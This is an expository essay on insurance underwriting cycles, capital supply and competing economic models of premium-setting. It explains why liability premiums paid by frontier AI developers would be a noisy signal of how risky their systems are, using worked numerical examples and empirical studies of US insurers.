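# Insurance Underwriting Cycles and Capital Supply as Noise in Premium-Based Estimates of Frontier AI Risk

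## What a premium is made of

An insurance premium is the price a policyholder pays an insurer to take on the cost of a possible loss. Premiums rise and fall over the years, sometimes steeply, even when the chance of a loss has hardly changed. Periods when cover is scarce and expensive alternate irregularly with periods when it is plentiful and cheap. The industry calls this the underwriting cycle, and much of it comes from changes in the amount of money available to back policies.

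The underwriting cycle matters for AI because some writers on AI policy would like to use premiums to gauge risk. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), may come to buy large amounts of liability cover. The price of that cover would then look like a market estimate of how dangerous their systems are, but its accuracy would depend on what else goes into the price.

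### Expected loss and loading

An insurer has to price a contract before it knows what the contract will cost, which could be anything from the paperwork alone to the whole sum insured. OpenActTexts' actuarial textbook *Premium Foundations* gives the accounting identity premium = loss + expense + underwriting profit. Since nobody knows the loss in advance, actuaries start with the expected loss, which is the average of the possible payouts weighted by their probabilities. Whatever the policyholder pays above the expected loss is the loading. Part of it covers salaries and brokers' commissions, and part goes to investors as a return on the capital that the insurer keeps in case claims come in far above the average.

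Actuaries call a price built up from costs in this way a technical price. For car insurance, which has a huge number of similar and mostly independent policies, the technical price is a decent guide to what customers pay. OpenActTexts notes that in other markets it is only one input to the market price. For much the same reason, a speaker on reinsurance pricing, in a session from ICMIF (the international federation of cooperative and mutual insurers), separates the cost of capital from the profit margin within the loading. In this account, the cost of capital is what shareholders require for putting up their money, and the profit margin is whatever the seller can get on top, which depends mostly on the state of the market.

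It is often handier to divide than to subtract. The premium divided by the expected loss is the multiple, so that

premium = expected loss × multiple.

An insurer might sell a policy with a limit of $100 million (the most it will pay) and an expected loss of 2% of the limit, or $2 million, per year. That expected loss could reflect a 2% chance of paying the full $100 million or a 4% chance of paying half of it. The policy costs $4 million at a multiple of 2 and $10 million at a multiple of 5, even though the contract and the danger are the same. Insurers also quote the premium as a share of the limit, called the rate on line, which here is 4% or 10%.

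Multiples are easiest to see in catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds lose money if a defined disaster happens, and they receive a yearly payment, called the spread, for bearing that risk. In its chart *Catastrophe bonds and ILS average multiple by year*, Artemis, a news and data service on this market, calculates the multiple as the spread divided by the modelled expected loss. Artemis also reports a calculation by the consultancy Lane Financial, in which a multiple of 2.13 on an expected loss of 2.56% gives a spread of 5.45%.

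Definitions of "multiple" vary. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI disasters, with a suggested price of 10% to 14% of the sum at risk and an estimated expected loss of 2%. The paper describes this as a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6 because it counts only the part of the price above expected loss. Under the ordinary definition, which divides the whole price by expected loss, the multiple is 5 to 7.

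### Working backwards from the price

The insurer usually keeps its own estimate of the expected loss private. An outsider who knows only that the $100 million policy costs $10 million has to assume how many times the expected loss the premium is. A multiple of 2 gives an expected loss of 5% of the limit per year, while a multiple of 5 gives 2%.

Changes over time have the same problem. If the premium rises from $4 million to $10 million from one year to the next, the risk may have risen from 2% to 5% while the multiple stayed at 2, or the multiple may have risen from 2 to 5 while the risk stayed at 2%. Both may also have risen, since a risk of 3.3% at a multiple of 3 gives about $10 million.

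The figures for AI cover allow an equally wide range of loss estimates. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, expects from conversations with insurers that a few might cover frontier developers for catastrophes, up to a few hundred million dollars, at about 6% to 10% of the limit. If the premium is twice the expected loss, those prices imply an expected loss of 3% to 5% of the limit a year. If it is five times the expected loss, they imply 1.2% to 2%. Trout puts typical premiums for cyber insurance at 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. The AI rates are at least twelve times as high, but insurers tend to charge more at first for a new risk because they understand it poorly, so the difference doesn't show that an AI policy is at least twelve times as likely to pay out.

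Even an outsider who knew the right multiple would learn only one insurer's opinion of its average payout under one contract. A catastrophe that does $50 billion of damage counts for no more in that average than one that does $100 million, because the policy limit caps both payouts. Reinsurers also arrive at different answers from the same set of catastrophe models, according to seminar slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2012).

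The same slides contain the formula that does most to explain why multiples vary:

premium before expenses = expected loss + target return × required capital.

Suppose the insurer sets aside $40 million of capital for the example policy and requires a 5% return on it. The charge for capital is $2 million, the premium is $4 million and the multiple is 2. If investors begin to require 20%, the charge rises to $8 million, the premium to $10 million and the multiple to 5, with no change in the risk.

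The multiple can also be high when capital is cheap. If the insurer still holds $40 million of capital at a cost of 5%, but the expected loss is only $0.5 million, the premium is $2.5 million, which is again 5 times the expected loss. Rare losses have high multiples because the insurer must hold the capital even when the loss is unlikely.

Reinsurers insure insurers, and they sell reinsurance in layers, each covering a slice of a large loss. In *Reinsurance Explained* (2025), Kate Bible, an actuary at the reinsurance broker Aon, gives an example in which a low layer that pays up to AUD 100 million might cost AUD 55 million a year, made up of 40 million for expected loss, 10 million for volatility and 5 million for expenses and profit. That premium is less than 1.4 times the expected loss. The highest layer might cost only 2% of its limit, but nearly all of that is the reinsurer's return on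 capital. These are round numbers for teaching, not market data. Cover for rare and very large AI losses would be much more like the top layer than the bottom one, so most of its premium would be a return on capital.

### From insurer to reinsurer to investor

An insurer sets aside $40 million for a policy that costs $2 million a year on average because a single claim can far exceed the premium. If the policy has a 2% chance each year of paying in full, the insurer on average pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $100 million in the other. A $4 million premium would cover only 4% of that claim.

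Selling more policies greatly reduces the capital needed per policy if losses are independent. With 100 such policies, expected claims are $200 million a year, and the insurer would face seven or more full losses in only about one year in 250. So $600 million would cover claims in almost any year. At a multiple of 2, premiums supply $400 million of that, and the insurer needs another $200 million of capital, or $2 million per policy. But if all the losses happen together, for example because every policyholder relies on the same faulty software, the insurer needs $10 billion. Ducoulombier, in *Do not mistake insurance profits for correct pricing*, names AI as a possible source of such highly correlated losses, unlike the largely independent events behind many insurance models.

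S&P Global Ratings also tests reinsurers against a one-in-250-year loss. According to its *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control*, 19 of the 20 reinsurers it follows as a benchmark would keep their capital and earnings scores after natural catastrophes on that scale.

An insurer can hold less capital by passing some of its risk to a reinsurer. Reinsurers can spread their risk across Florida hurricanes, Japanese earthquakes and Australian hail, so they need less capital for each, and Bible argues that they therefore charge less to take on a risk than an insurer's own shareholders would want for keeping it. Australian insurers paid about AUD 2.5 billion for natural-catastrophe reinsurance in the year to June 2025. Bible estimates that without it, their regulator would require them to hold AUD 57.1 billion of capital instead of AUD 18.6 billion, and they hold only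 AUD 33.9 billion. The exact saving deserves some caution, because Aon makes money by arranging reinsurance and the calculation rests on Aon's own estimate of how much cover insurers buy, but it seems hard to dispute that the saving is large.

Reinsurers, in turn, share the risk with investors such as pension funds and hedge funds, whose money the industry calls alternative capital. With a catastrophe bond, investors pay the full sum at risk into a separate legal entity at the start. They collect their spread as long as nothing happens, and they lose some or all of their money if the disaster occurs. The capital for a bad year is therefore the whole limit, held in safe assets. According to Aon's figures in Bible, alternative capital was USD 115 billion in 2024, out of USD 715 billion behind reinsurance worldwide.

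The policyholder sees a single premium, but it has to pay everyone along the chain. If any of them wants a better return, the premium can rise even though the policyholder's own risk has not changed.

### Hard and soft markets

Capacity is the amount of cover insurers are able and willing to sell, given their capital. When capacity is short, prices rise and insurers turn business away, which is called a hard market. In a soft market, capacity is ample and prices fall as insurers compete for customers.

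The supply of insurance depends as much on insurers' willingness to take on risk as on their ability to do so. The broker Marsh's index of commercial insurance prices rose 22% in the last quarter of 2020 and 18% in the first quarter of 2021. The Society of Actuaries' *Understanding the Current Underwriting Cycle* attributes the tight capacity of that period mostly to a reduced appetite for risk. Insurers and reinsurers had raised close to USD 15 billion of new equity in 2020, so capital was not especially scarce.

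By late 2026 the market is soft. Hemenway (2026), in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*, reports that global commercial rates fell for a ninth straight quarter. Willard (2026), in *Global property insurance rates fall 10% in Q3'26*, reports that property rates fell faster, by 12% in the second quarter and 10% in the third. The world's buildings are unlikely to have become that much safer. Ducoulombier attributes the fall in catastrophe reinsurance prices to abundant capital, and points out that even record wildfire losses in 2025 did not stop it.

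Insurers change their terms as well as their prices over the cycle. In a hard market they offer lower limits, raise deductibles (the first part of a loss, which the policyholder bears) and exclude more kinds of event. In a soft market they reverse these changes. The January 2023 reinsurance renewals are a good example of hardening. Reinsurers' capital had dropped more in 2022 than in any other year of the decade. Hurricane Ian contributed, but Bible attributes most of the drop to investment losses. Prices for US property catastrophe cover then reached their highest level in decades. Reinsurers also narrowed their definitions of what they covered and made insurers keep more of each loss. In Australia and New Zealand, where most renewals came in July, catastrophe programmes that had been likely to pay out about once every three years became likely to pay out about once every six.

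None of that is visible to someone who follows the premium alone. Go back to the $100 million policy at $4 million. Suppose that next year it still costs $4 million, but the insurer has raised the deductible and excluded one type of incident, and the expected loss has gone from $2 million to $1 million. The multiple has doubled, from 2 to 4, and the premium has not moved. (It would be a mistake to treat every hard market as pure capital shortage, either. In 2023 reinsurers were also revising upwards their view of losses from floods, hail and storms, which is a change of mind about the risk itself.)

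### Premiums as a signal about AI

Premiums reflect much besides AI risk, but people use them to learn about it mainly because the alternatives have problems of their own. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that auditors whom developers choose and pay have a reason to be lenient, while an insurer has a reason to be right, because it pays in claims if it charges too little and loses the client if it charges too much. The insurer would stake its own money on an estimate made outside the AI companies, and would have to make a new one at each renewal. A premium signal is an inference of this kind, from the price of cover to the size of the risk. Weil does not extend the argument to the worst cases. An insurer can lose no more than it has, so catastrophes far beyond its means are unlikely to affect what it charges.

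However, the discipline that Weil describes depends on differences between rivals' quotes. An insurer whose quote is 50% above its rivals' will lose the client, but it probably won't if all their quotes rise together, as happens when the cost of capital rises across the market. Competition also doesn't always make premiums more accurate. Trout notes that insurers may underprice a new risk to win market share and gather data on losses, and that soft markets add to the pressure to do so.

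A developer's premium might rise from $4 million to $6 million at renewal because test results alarmed the underwriters, because their reinsurers had a bad year in the bond market, or both. The increase alone doesn't show how much of it is due to AI risk.

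## Models of how capital supply moves premiums

In the simplest model of insurance pricing, a bad year for reinsurers would have no effect on the developer's premium. Capital moves freely in this model, so whenever insurance pays investors slightly more than other investments of similar risk, new capital arrives and competition removes the difference. The premium then equals the expected loss (less the interest insurers earn before they pay claims) plus expenses, taxes and an ordinary return on capital. Cummins and Danzon (1997), in *Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows in Insurance Markets*, call this the arbitrage model and point out that it can't explain why insurers would refuse to sell cover, or charge an unfair price, unless regulators interfere or some part of the market works badly.

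If the arbitrage model were right, a change in premiums would be good evidence of a change in risk or costs. Each competing model drops a different assumption, and their predictions differ even on whether a loss of capital raises or lowers premiums.

### Capacity constraints

The best-known rival is the capacity-constraint model of the economists Anne Gron and Ralph Winter, which Winter set out in *The Dynamics of Competitive Insurance Markets* (1994). In this model, losses are partly correlated, so insurers cannot eliminate bad years by selling more policies. Regulators or customers require insurers to be able to pay every claim even in a bad year. Raising money from outside investors costs insurers more than keeping their own profits.

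Suppose an insurance industry pays out $10 per policy on average but $40 per policy in a bad year, and buyers want 80 million policies at any price. (Interest and expenses don't matter here.) In a bad year insurers would owe $3.2 billion, which they can pay only out of premiums and capital. At a premium of $10 they collect $800 million, so they need $2.4 billion of capital, or $30 per policy.

With $3 billion of capital they have money to spare, and competition keeps the premium at $10. With $2 billion, each policy has only $25 of capital behind it. The other $15 has to come from the premium, which therefore rises by half although the risk is the same. An outsider who took the premium for the expected loss would conclude that policies had become 50% more dangerous. In general,

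premium = $40 − capital per policy, with a minimum of $10.

Because of the minimum, the effect of a loss of capital depends on how much capital insurers had before it. Losing $600 million leaves the premium at $10 if they had $3 billion, but raises it to $17.50 if they had $2.4 billion. The rise is smaller if some buyers drop out. If each extra dollar on the premium reduces sales by 2 million policies, insurers with $2 billion of capital end up selling about 74 million policies at a premium of about $13.

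High premiums also help end the shortage. At a premium of $15, insurers make an average profit of $5 on each of 80 million policies, or $400 million in total, which is enough to bring their capital back from $2 billion to $2.4 billion in one average year. Real recoveries seem to be slower. *External Financing and Insurance Cycles* (Gron and Lucas, 1998) identifies three periods of high prices and restricted supply in the United States between 1967 and the early 1990s, each lasting about two years.

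The model also explains soft markets. Holding capital is costly, largely because of taxes, so premiums have to average more than $10 over the long run. But Winter stresses that an insurer with spare capital can't return it to shareholders and raise it again later without cost. Insurers therefore keep the spare capital and use it to compete, and premiums fall below their long-run level until the next shock. According to Harrington, Niehaus and Yu's *Insurance Price Volatility and Underwriting Cycles* (2013), some economists, including Gron, instead treat soft-market prices as the normal level and only hard-market prices as a departure from it. A soft-market premium is therefore either about right or too low, depending on which view is correct.

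The arithmetic is the same whether insurers lost the capital to a hurricane, to asbestos claims or in the bond market. Harrington, Niehaus and Yu draw the same conclusion from a model by Froot and Stein, in which an insurer's prices depend on its capital, so a shock in one line of business affects prices in all lines. (Froot and O'Connell tested a version of this on catastrophe reinsurance.) An insurer that covers both Florida homes and AI developers would charge the developers more after a bad hurricane season.

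Regulation can make the shortage worse. Some regulators limit an insurer's premiums to a multiple of its capital. In the example, when capital falls from $3 billion to $2 billion and the price rises, premiums go from 27% to 60% of capital. Winter showed that such a limit can force insurers to cut supply further just as premiums are rising.

The basic model does not explain why some buyers can't get cover at all. If premiums are free to rise, anyone willing to pay $15 should get a policy. *Availability Crises in Insurance Markets* calls rationing the most prominent feature of insurance crises and tries to explain it by adding asymmetric information to the capacity-constraint model. Rationing is a problem for premium-based estimates because a developer that every insurer has turned down has no premium to observe.

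### Why new capital is slow to arrive

An insurer can add capacity just by raising money, without the delay a car maker faces in building a factory. Gron and Lucas point out that new capital could support new policies almost as soon as it arrived, so the capacity-constraint model needs a reason why investors would hold back.

Selling shares is costly because investors tend to treat a share issue as bad news. Managers know more than investors about what their company is worth, and they gain most by selling shares when the price is too high. Gron and Lucas cite research by Asquith and Mullins, who found that an industrial company's share price falls by 2% to 3% on average when it announces an issue. For a typical company, the lost value equals about 20% of the money it raises.

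If insurers face a similar cost, it is enough to sustain the $15 premium in the example. An insurer that sells one more policy at $15 needs $25 of new capital and makes an average profit of $5, or 20%. At any lower premium, a year's profit would not cover the cost of raising the capital. Above $15 it would, so insurers would sell shares and the extra capital would bring the premium back down. The premium can therefore move anywhere between $10 and $15 with no change in the risk. (This counts only one year's profit. An insurer that expected the hard market to last would raise money sooner, and the range would be narrower.)

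*Risk Appetite Fluctuations in the Insurance Industry* (Luciano and Rochet, 2021) builds a full model on much the same logic. The industry's capital moves between two limits. Insurers sell shares only at the lower limit, where an extra dollar inside the company is worth a dollar plus the cost of raising it. They pay dividends only at the upper limit, where an extra dollar inside the company is worth exactly a dollar. Between the limits, the loading rises as the industry's total capital falls. Because random losses on claims and investments drive these movements, the cycles have no fixed length.

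Old claims are another obstacle, and the central one for Cummins and Danzon. Suppose an insurer has $90 million and discovers that it owes $100 million on policies it sold years ago. If it raises $20 million from new investors, the first $10 million goes to old policyholders, who would otherwise have been underpaid and who pay nothing extra in return. That leaves only $10 million of the new money in the company, so the investors will invest only if new policies are profitable enough to make up the difference.

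Insurers could rebuild their capital by cutting dividends instead, but managers dislike doing so. Gron and Lucas found that dividends fell much less than earnings in 1984–85. Stock market conditions also matter. Insurers in their data issued no shares in 1974 or 1975, when capital seems to have been short, but made 58 issues worth almost $5.9 billion in 1985 and 1986. Of the 137 issues that Gron and Lucas could match to market conditions, 66 came in "hot" periods for share issues generally and only 10 in "cold" ones. So how long a hard market lasts may depend partly on how willing investors are to buy shares.

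### When investors cannot tell who was hit

Winter argued in *The Liability Insurance Market* (1991) that uncertainty and unequal information could fully explain the behaviour of the insurance market. Dicks and Garven (2018), in *A Theory of Capital-Driven Cycles in Insurance*, work out one way this could happen. After an earthquake, everyone knows that some insurers face large claims, but only the insurers know which. Those with large losses have a strong incentive to say they are sound. Investors can't check, so they demand the same high return from every insurer.

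The size of the increase depends on the condition of the damaged insurers. Suppose the earthquake hit a quarter of the industry. If investors would recover nothing from those insurers, the sound ones have to promise a third more than they otherwise would, because only three in four borrowers will repay. If damaged insurers can still repay unless a second catastrophe hits them, and catastrophes occur in one year out of ten, the increase is only about 0.6%. The model therefore produces a severe hard market mainly when investors fear that many insurers are close to ruin.

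In this model, premiums rise and insurers sell less cover after a catastrophe, even though the catastrophe carries no information about future losses. In the published version, *Asymmetric information and insurance cycles* (2022), Dicks and Garven attribute the shortage of capital to investors not knowing each insurer's exposure, so the shortage doesn't depend on fees or other explicit costs of raising money.

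Their model also helps to show which kinds of insurance are most sensitive to the cost of capital. When insurers can raise capital efficiently, the premium per dollar of cover is

p<sub>H</sub> − (1 − θ)(p<sub>H</sub> − p<sub>L</sub>) / γ.

Here θ is the chance that a catastrophe hits the insurer, p<sub>H</sub> and p<sub>L</sub> are the chances of a claim with and without one, and γ is one plus the cost of capital. Two lines of insurance might both have a 2% chance of a claim overall, with a catastrophe one year in 20. In the first, the chance of a claim is about 1.9% in ordinary years and 4% in a catastrophe. In the second, it is 1% and 21%. If the cost of capital rises from 5% to 20%, the premium for $100 of cover rises 11% in the first line, from $2.10 to $2.33, and 78% in the second, from $2.90 to $5.17.

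Dicks and Garven use this difference to explain why life and health insurance have no comparable cycle. They also find that cycles are milder when catastrophes are frequent, because insurers save up for them. For a given overall chance that an insurer is hit, cycles are worse when catastrophes are rare and affect many insurers at once. Large AI losses could well fit that description.

### Insurers that can fail

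The capacity-constraint model assumes that insurers will always pay claims. Cummins and Danzon object that about 10 US property and liability insurers failed each year from 1969 to 1983, and 32 a year from 1984 to 1990. They compare an insurance policy to a bond issued by a risky company, because the buyer pays less if the insurer may be unable to pay claims.

This can reverse the effect of a capital shock. Suppose the industry with $2 billion of capital can sell policies that it could not pay in full in a bad year. Bad years come one year in ten, and buyers care only about their average payout. At a premium of $9.44, insurers would have $34.44 behind each policy and would fall $5.56 short in a bad year. The shortfall costs the buyer an average of 56 cents a year, so the premium is 56 cents below the full $10. The same loss of capital that raised the premium to $15 in the capacity-constraint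 model now lowers it by almost 6%.

Whether premiums rise or fall after a capital shock depends mostly on how buyers respond to a weakened insurer. In Cummins and Danzon's model, buyers are partly loyal because an insurer and its client learn about each other over time and lose that knowledge if the client leaves. The knowledge is worth less if the insurer may not survive, so a weakened insurer may have to cut its prices to keep its clients. But if the shock makes new capital much more expensive, the price can rise, as it does in the capacity-constraint model. Cummins and Danzon's estimates for the 1980s point to a fall.

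Cummins and Danzon contrast their model with an earlier one by Julie Cagle and Scott Harrington, in which insurers can also fail but premiums rise after a shock that depletes capital. If demand barely responds to price or to the insurer's safety, the increase is too small to restore all the lost capital. If buyers are more sensitive to either, the increase is even smaller.

When buyers can see how safe an insurer is, a better-capitalised insurer can charge more than a weaker rival at the same time. Premiums can still rise across the market after a shock, because that is a change over time rather than a difference between insurers. But differences between insurers add another source of error, because a cheap AI policy might mean that the risk is low or that the insurer could not pay a large claim.

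### Lags in data and regulation

Some explanations of the cycle don't involve capital. Emilio Venezian argued that insurers create cycles by projecting past costs into the future. Feldblum, in *Underwriting Cycles and Business Strategies*, explains why rates lag behind costs. Actuaries usually need at least two years of claims data, which take several months to mature and process. Analysing and filing new rates takes about six months more, and the rates then stay in force for a year. As a result, the average loss in the data is often three or four years older than the average policy sold at the new rates.

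When insurers set premiums using old data, the premiums can reflect a real change in risk late and then exaggerate it. Suppose the expected loss on a policy rises steadily from $10 to $13 over three years and then stays there. An insurer whose data are three years old still charges $10 when the expected loss reaches $13. Three years later, its data show a rise of $1 a year. If it extends that trend to the present, it charges $16, although the expected loss is still $13.

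J. David Cummins and Jean-François Outreville argued that slow data, regulatory approval, annual renewals and accounting conventions could produce cycles even if insurers forecast sensibly. The effect of regulation is disputed. Harrington, Niehaus and Yu note that approval rules might also dampen the cycle by stopping insurers from cutting prices too far in soft markets.

In a pure lag model, unlike in the capacity-constraint model, investment losses such as those from a bond market crash do not affect premiums, because they do not appear in the claims data. Large claims do affect premiums, but only later and only in the line where they occurred.

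Feldblum is unconvinced by the lag explanations. In the early 1980s, insurers kept cutting prices even though they knew that the cost of general liability claims was rising quickly. Feldblum argues that the cycle lies in the gap between the rates actuaries recommend and the prices insurers charge, so slow actuarial data can't be the main cause. But lags can explain regular swings in profits better than capital shocks can. Harrington, Niehaus and Yu observe that profits in some periods seem to depend on the results of the previous two years, a pattern that can produce such swings and that shock models don't readily explain.

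### Price wars and optimistic bidders

Feldblum himself attributes the cycle to recurring price wars among insurers. Drivers and employers often have to buy insurance by law, so total demand hardly changes with price, and the industry as a whole can charge well above its costs. But insurers sell similar policies, and new insurers are easy to set up. High profits therefore attract newcomers, who have to undercut existing insurers to win business.

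Small insurers have a similar incentive. Feldblum imagines a market in which any price cut immediately wins every customer, but rivals respond by cutting their own prices to cost, after which nobody makes a profit. An insurer that cuts its price therefore gains one year of the whole industry's profit but gives up its own future profits. If insurers discount future profits at 10% a year, those of an insurer with half the market are worth 5.5 times the industry's annual profit, so it has good reason not to cut. For an insurer with 2% of the market, they are worth only 0.22 times the industry's annual profit, which makes the price cut very attractive.

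Real customers switch more slowly, so large insurers can ignore the first price cuts. If insurers with a tenth of the market cut prices and grow by 10% in a year, the others lose only about 1% of their business. Once insurers with half the market do the same, the others lose a tenth of their business and have to respond. Feldblum argues that they deliberately cut prices below cost to persuade aggressive rivals to give up. After two or three years of losses, almost every insurer wants higher prices, but none wants to raise them first. In US car insurance, a rate increase by State Farm, the market leader, serves as the signal. Other insurers follow, profits recover, and the next round of price cutting begins.

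In a price war, competition can push the premium below the expected loss, which never happened in the worked example. The multiple then falls below 1, and an outsider who assumed that insurers always charge at least the expected loss would underestimate the risk.

Premiums can also fall too low because some insurers are too optimistic. Suppose ten insurers estimate a loss that averages $10, and their estimates run from $8 to $12. Even if their errors cancel out, the buyer takes the lowest offer, which is likely to come from the insurer with the lowest estimate. Scott Harrington and Patricia Danzon, whom Feldblum cites, suggest that established insurers learn to correct for this "winner's curse", while inexperienced ones may not. Insurers may not make this correction for AI risk, because it is so new that all of them are inexperienced with it.

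Feldblum admits having no data on what causes the cycle and supports the argument mainly with comparisons to other industries. Competition alone could still produce a cycle. *An agent based model of the automobile insurance market* generates one in a simulation without capital shocks, regulation, irrational forecasts or information delays.

The table compares the models' predictions for what happens after insurers lose a large amount of capital for a reason that does not change future claims. The last column matters most for AI cover because it shows whether losses elsewhere could move an AI premium.

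| Model | Price | Quantity of cover | Unrelated lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage | No change | No change | No change |
| Capacity constraint | Rises if capital falls below what insurers need | Falls, unless buyers want the same amount at any price | Price rises if the same capital backs them |
| Asymmetric information | Rises, even at insurers that lost nothing | Falls | Price rises wherever insurers need new capital, most of all in catastrophe-prone lines |
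| Insolvency risk | Rises or falls, depending on how buyers respond to weaker insurers | Falls at weakened insurers if buyers leave | Price can move at any insurer that the loss has weakened |
| Lags | No change after an investment loss; a late rise, possibly too large, after heavy claims | Little change | No change |
| Price wars | No direct effect; price depends on the stage of the price war | Little change in total, but customers move between insurers | No direct effect |

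## Evidence from insurers' accounts over time

Most tests of these models rely on the yearly accounts of US insurers, since the prices of individual policies are seldom public. The accounts show the premiums an insurer collected and the claims it has paid or expects to pay. The loss ratio is claims divided by premiums, and the combined ratio adds expenses to the claims. Both ratios rise when premiums fall relative to claims, so economists use them as rough inverse measures of price.

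### Looking for a regular cycle

The standard test asks whether this year's ratio depends on the ratios of the previous two years:

this year's ratio = a + b × last year's ratio + c × the ratio two years ago + a random error.

If b is positive and c is negative, a bad year tends to make the next year bad too, but it pushes the year after that in the other direction. When b² + 4c is below zero, the ratio overshoots its average and swings back, in a wave that gradually dies out. The length of the wave in years is

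length = 2π / arccos(b / (2√(−c))).

In 1987 Cummins and Outreville ran this test on 13 countries with data from 1957 to 1979 and found a wave in 10 of them. For the United States they estimated b at 0.90 and c at −0.77, which gives a wave of 6.1 years. With those values, if heavy claims push the ratio 10 points above its average, it is still 9 points above after one year and almost back to average after two. It is more than 6 points below average after three and four years, and about 4 points above after six.

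The cycle length is very sensitive to c. Using 41 years of US data, Meier (2006) again estimated b at 0.90 but put c at −0.33, which gives a longer cycle of 9.4 years. Boyer, Jacquier and Van Norden (2012), in *Are Underwriting Cycles Real and Forecastable?*, used data from 1967 to 2004 and estimated 8.6 or 10.9 years, depending on how they handled the long-run trend. Neither figure is precise, because 38 years of data cover only about four cycles of that length.

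Boyer and colleagues' main objection is that such waves can appear by chance. If someone picked b and c at random from the values that keep the ratio stable, two-thirds of the picks would imply a wave. The earlier studies they counted found waves in 80 of 134 data series, or 60%. Boyer and colleagues conclude that economists saw cycles because they expected to.

That comparison only partly weakens the earliest US result, because the two-thirds figure describes random coefficients rather than data without a cycle. If each year's result were independent of the last, the test would find a false wave only about half the time. When b is 0.90, a wave appears once c falls below about −0.20. The estimate of −0.77 for 1957–79 is more than four standard errors below that threshold (a standard error is the typical size of an estimate's sampling error). The estimate of −0.40 for 1967–2004 is only about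 one standard error below the corresponding threshold. A regular cycle therefore seems plausible in the early data but doubtful in the later data.

Forecasting matters more to anyone who hopes to correct a premium for the state of the market. Boyer and colleagues fitted eight methods of separating a cycle from the trend to data up to 1980, then used them to forecast the changes from 1981 onwards. The best method had a typical error of 4.32 points one year ahead, compared with 4.42 for a plain regression on past ratios with no separate estimate of a cycle. That difference could easily have arisen by chance.

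They also tested four of these methods on artificial data that contained a cycle. When the cycle was very persistent, the methods detected predictable changes in the loss ratio in 36% to 90% of trials. When it was about as strong as the one they had estimated in the real data, the rate was 4% to 11%, hardly better than the 5% expected from false alarms. So the failed forecasts don't prove there is no cycle, but a cycle too weak for these methods to detect would not help much in correcting a premium.

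*Underwriting Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance* gives more support to the existence of a cycle, reporting one of 8 to 9 years in US loss ratios. It also reports that models forecast better when they mark the dates of catastrophes. Nobody knows those dates in advance, so these findings still can't be used to predict when the next hard market will come.

Insurance prices can rise and fall with capital at irregular intervals, because the losses that deplete capital are random. In Winter's version of the capacity-constraint model, this year's price depends only on last year's, so prices recover gradually and do not cycle. According to Harrington, Niehaus and Yu, Winter suggested that policies overlapping from one year to the next might explain why the price two years earlier also has an effect.

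Much of the later research no longer assumes that underwriting cycles are regular. Grace (2021), in *Loss Ratio Dynamics*, studies hard and soft markets in quarterly data on individual insurers without requiring them to form a classic cycle. Browne, Hoyt and Marais (2022), in *A Reexamination of Excess Returns and the Underwriting Cycle*, accept that prices may be neither periodic nor forecastable, and attribute the swings between 1980 and 2021 mostly to shifts in supply.

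One of their results fits the capacity-constraint model poorly, though. Combined ratios were lower, meaning underwriting was more profitable, when the industry held more capital. Browne and colleagues interpret this as market discipline. Long-run trends may also explain part of this result, since insurers' financial strength and underwriting results both improved over those four decades. Shareholder-owned insurers as a group made no underwriting profit in any quarter of the 1980s or 1990s.

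An outsider would therefore need a measure of insurers' capital, rather than the current stage of a six-year cycle, to correct an AI premium for the effects of capital supply.

### Margins and capital

Gron (1994), in *Evidence of Capacity Constraints in Insurance Markets*, directly compared capacity with the margin between the price of insurance and its costs other than capital, using US industry data for 1949 to 1990. Margins grew faster when capacity was low at the start of the year or fell during the year. A fall in capacity was also followed by wider margins the next year, but a rise generally had no significant effect. Capacity tended to grow after margins widened.

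The capacity-constraint model predicts this asymmetry, because extra capital makes no difference to insurers that already have enough. The timing of hard markets also fits the model. Gron and Lucas measure capacity as the industry's net worth (its assets minus what it owes) divided by its average over the previous five years. This ratio reached low points in 1969, 1974 and 1984, each time just before margins rose.

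A second paper, Gron's *Capacity Constraints and Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance Markets* (1994), looks at four lines of insurance separately and finds that unexpected falls in capacity raised prices and profits. But as Cummins and Danzon point out, Gron's results support the capacity-constraint model only for "short-tail" lines such as fire insurance, where insurers pay nearly all claims within about two years, and not for "long-tail" lines such as general liability, where claims took about five years to pay on average. AI liability would probably be long-tail, so the clearest evidence for the model comes from a different kind of insurance.

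### How insurers rebuild their capital

Gron and Lucas studied what keeps new capital away in a hard market, using 171 share issues and 142 debt issues by US property and liability insurers and related companies from 1970 to 1993. In the recoveries from the period's three hard markets, the money raised from these issues equalled only 13% of the increase in shareholder-owned insurers' net worth in 1970, 4% in 1976 and about a third in 1985. Most of the rest came from retained profits, so policyholders paid for much of the rebuilding of capital through higher premiums.

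But raising money doesn't seem to have been especially expensive. In 113 cases where Gron and Lucas could measure the reaction, the insurer's share price fell by an average of 1.1% on the day it announced a share issue, well below the 2% to 3% usual for industrial companies. If insurers' costs were in proportion to these falls, they would lose about 9% of the money raised instead of 20%. The premium in the earlier example could then rise only to about $12.40, instead of $15, before new capital came in.

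The true cost may have been higher, because the data include only insurers that issued shares, and those facing the worst terms presumably did not. The average fall was 0.7% when the market for share issues was "hot" and 1.6% when it was not, though the samples are too small to give much confidence in any of these averages.

Gron and Lucas also seriously consider that capital may not be the main cause. Bad news about claims could both reduce insurers' net worth and lead them to expect higher costs, and premiums would then rise even if capital were easy to raise. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, partly because insurers also ration cover when prices are high.

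### Why weaker insurers may charge less

Cummins and Danzon used data on individual insurers instead of industry totals. Their sample covers 45 insurers from 1980 to 1988, which collected about 75% of the industry's premiums and 85% of its general liability premiums. They define price as premiums minus expenses and policyholder dividends, divided by the value of claims discounted for the interest that insurers earn before they pay. The average price was 1.13, so premiums after expenses and dividends were on average 13% higher than discounted claims.

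Insurers with more capital charged more. One with capital equal to 35% of its liabilities charged about 2.6% more than one with 25%, other things equal, according to the study's preferred statistical method; a simpler method gives 4.2%. When an insurer discovered extra claims on old policies equal to 10% of its liabilities, its price the next year was about 3.6% lower. One would expect this pattern if buyers avoid insurers that might fail.

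*Underwriting Strategy and the Underwriting Cycle in Medical Malpractice Insurance* (Lei and Browne, 2017) reconciles this finding with Gron's by separating changes over time from differences between insurers, so the two conflict less directly than they seem to.

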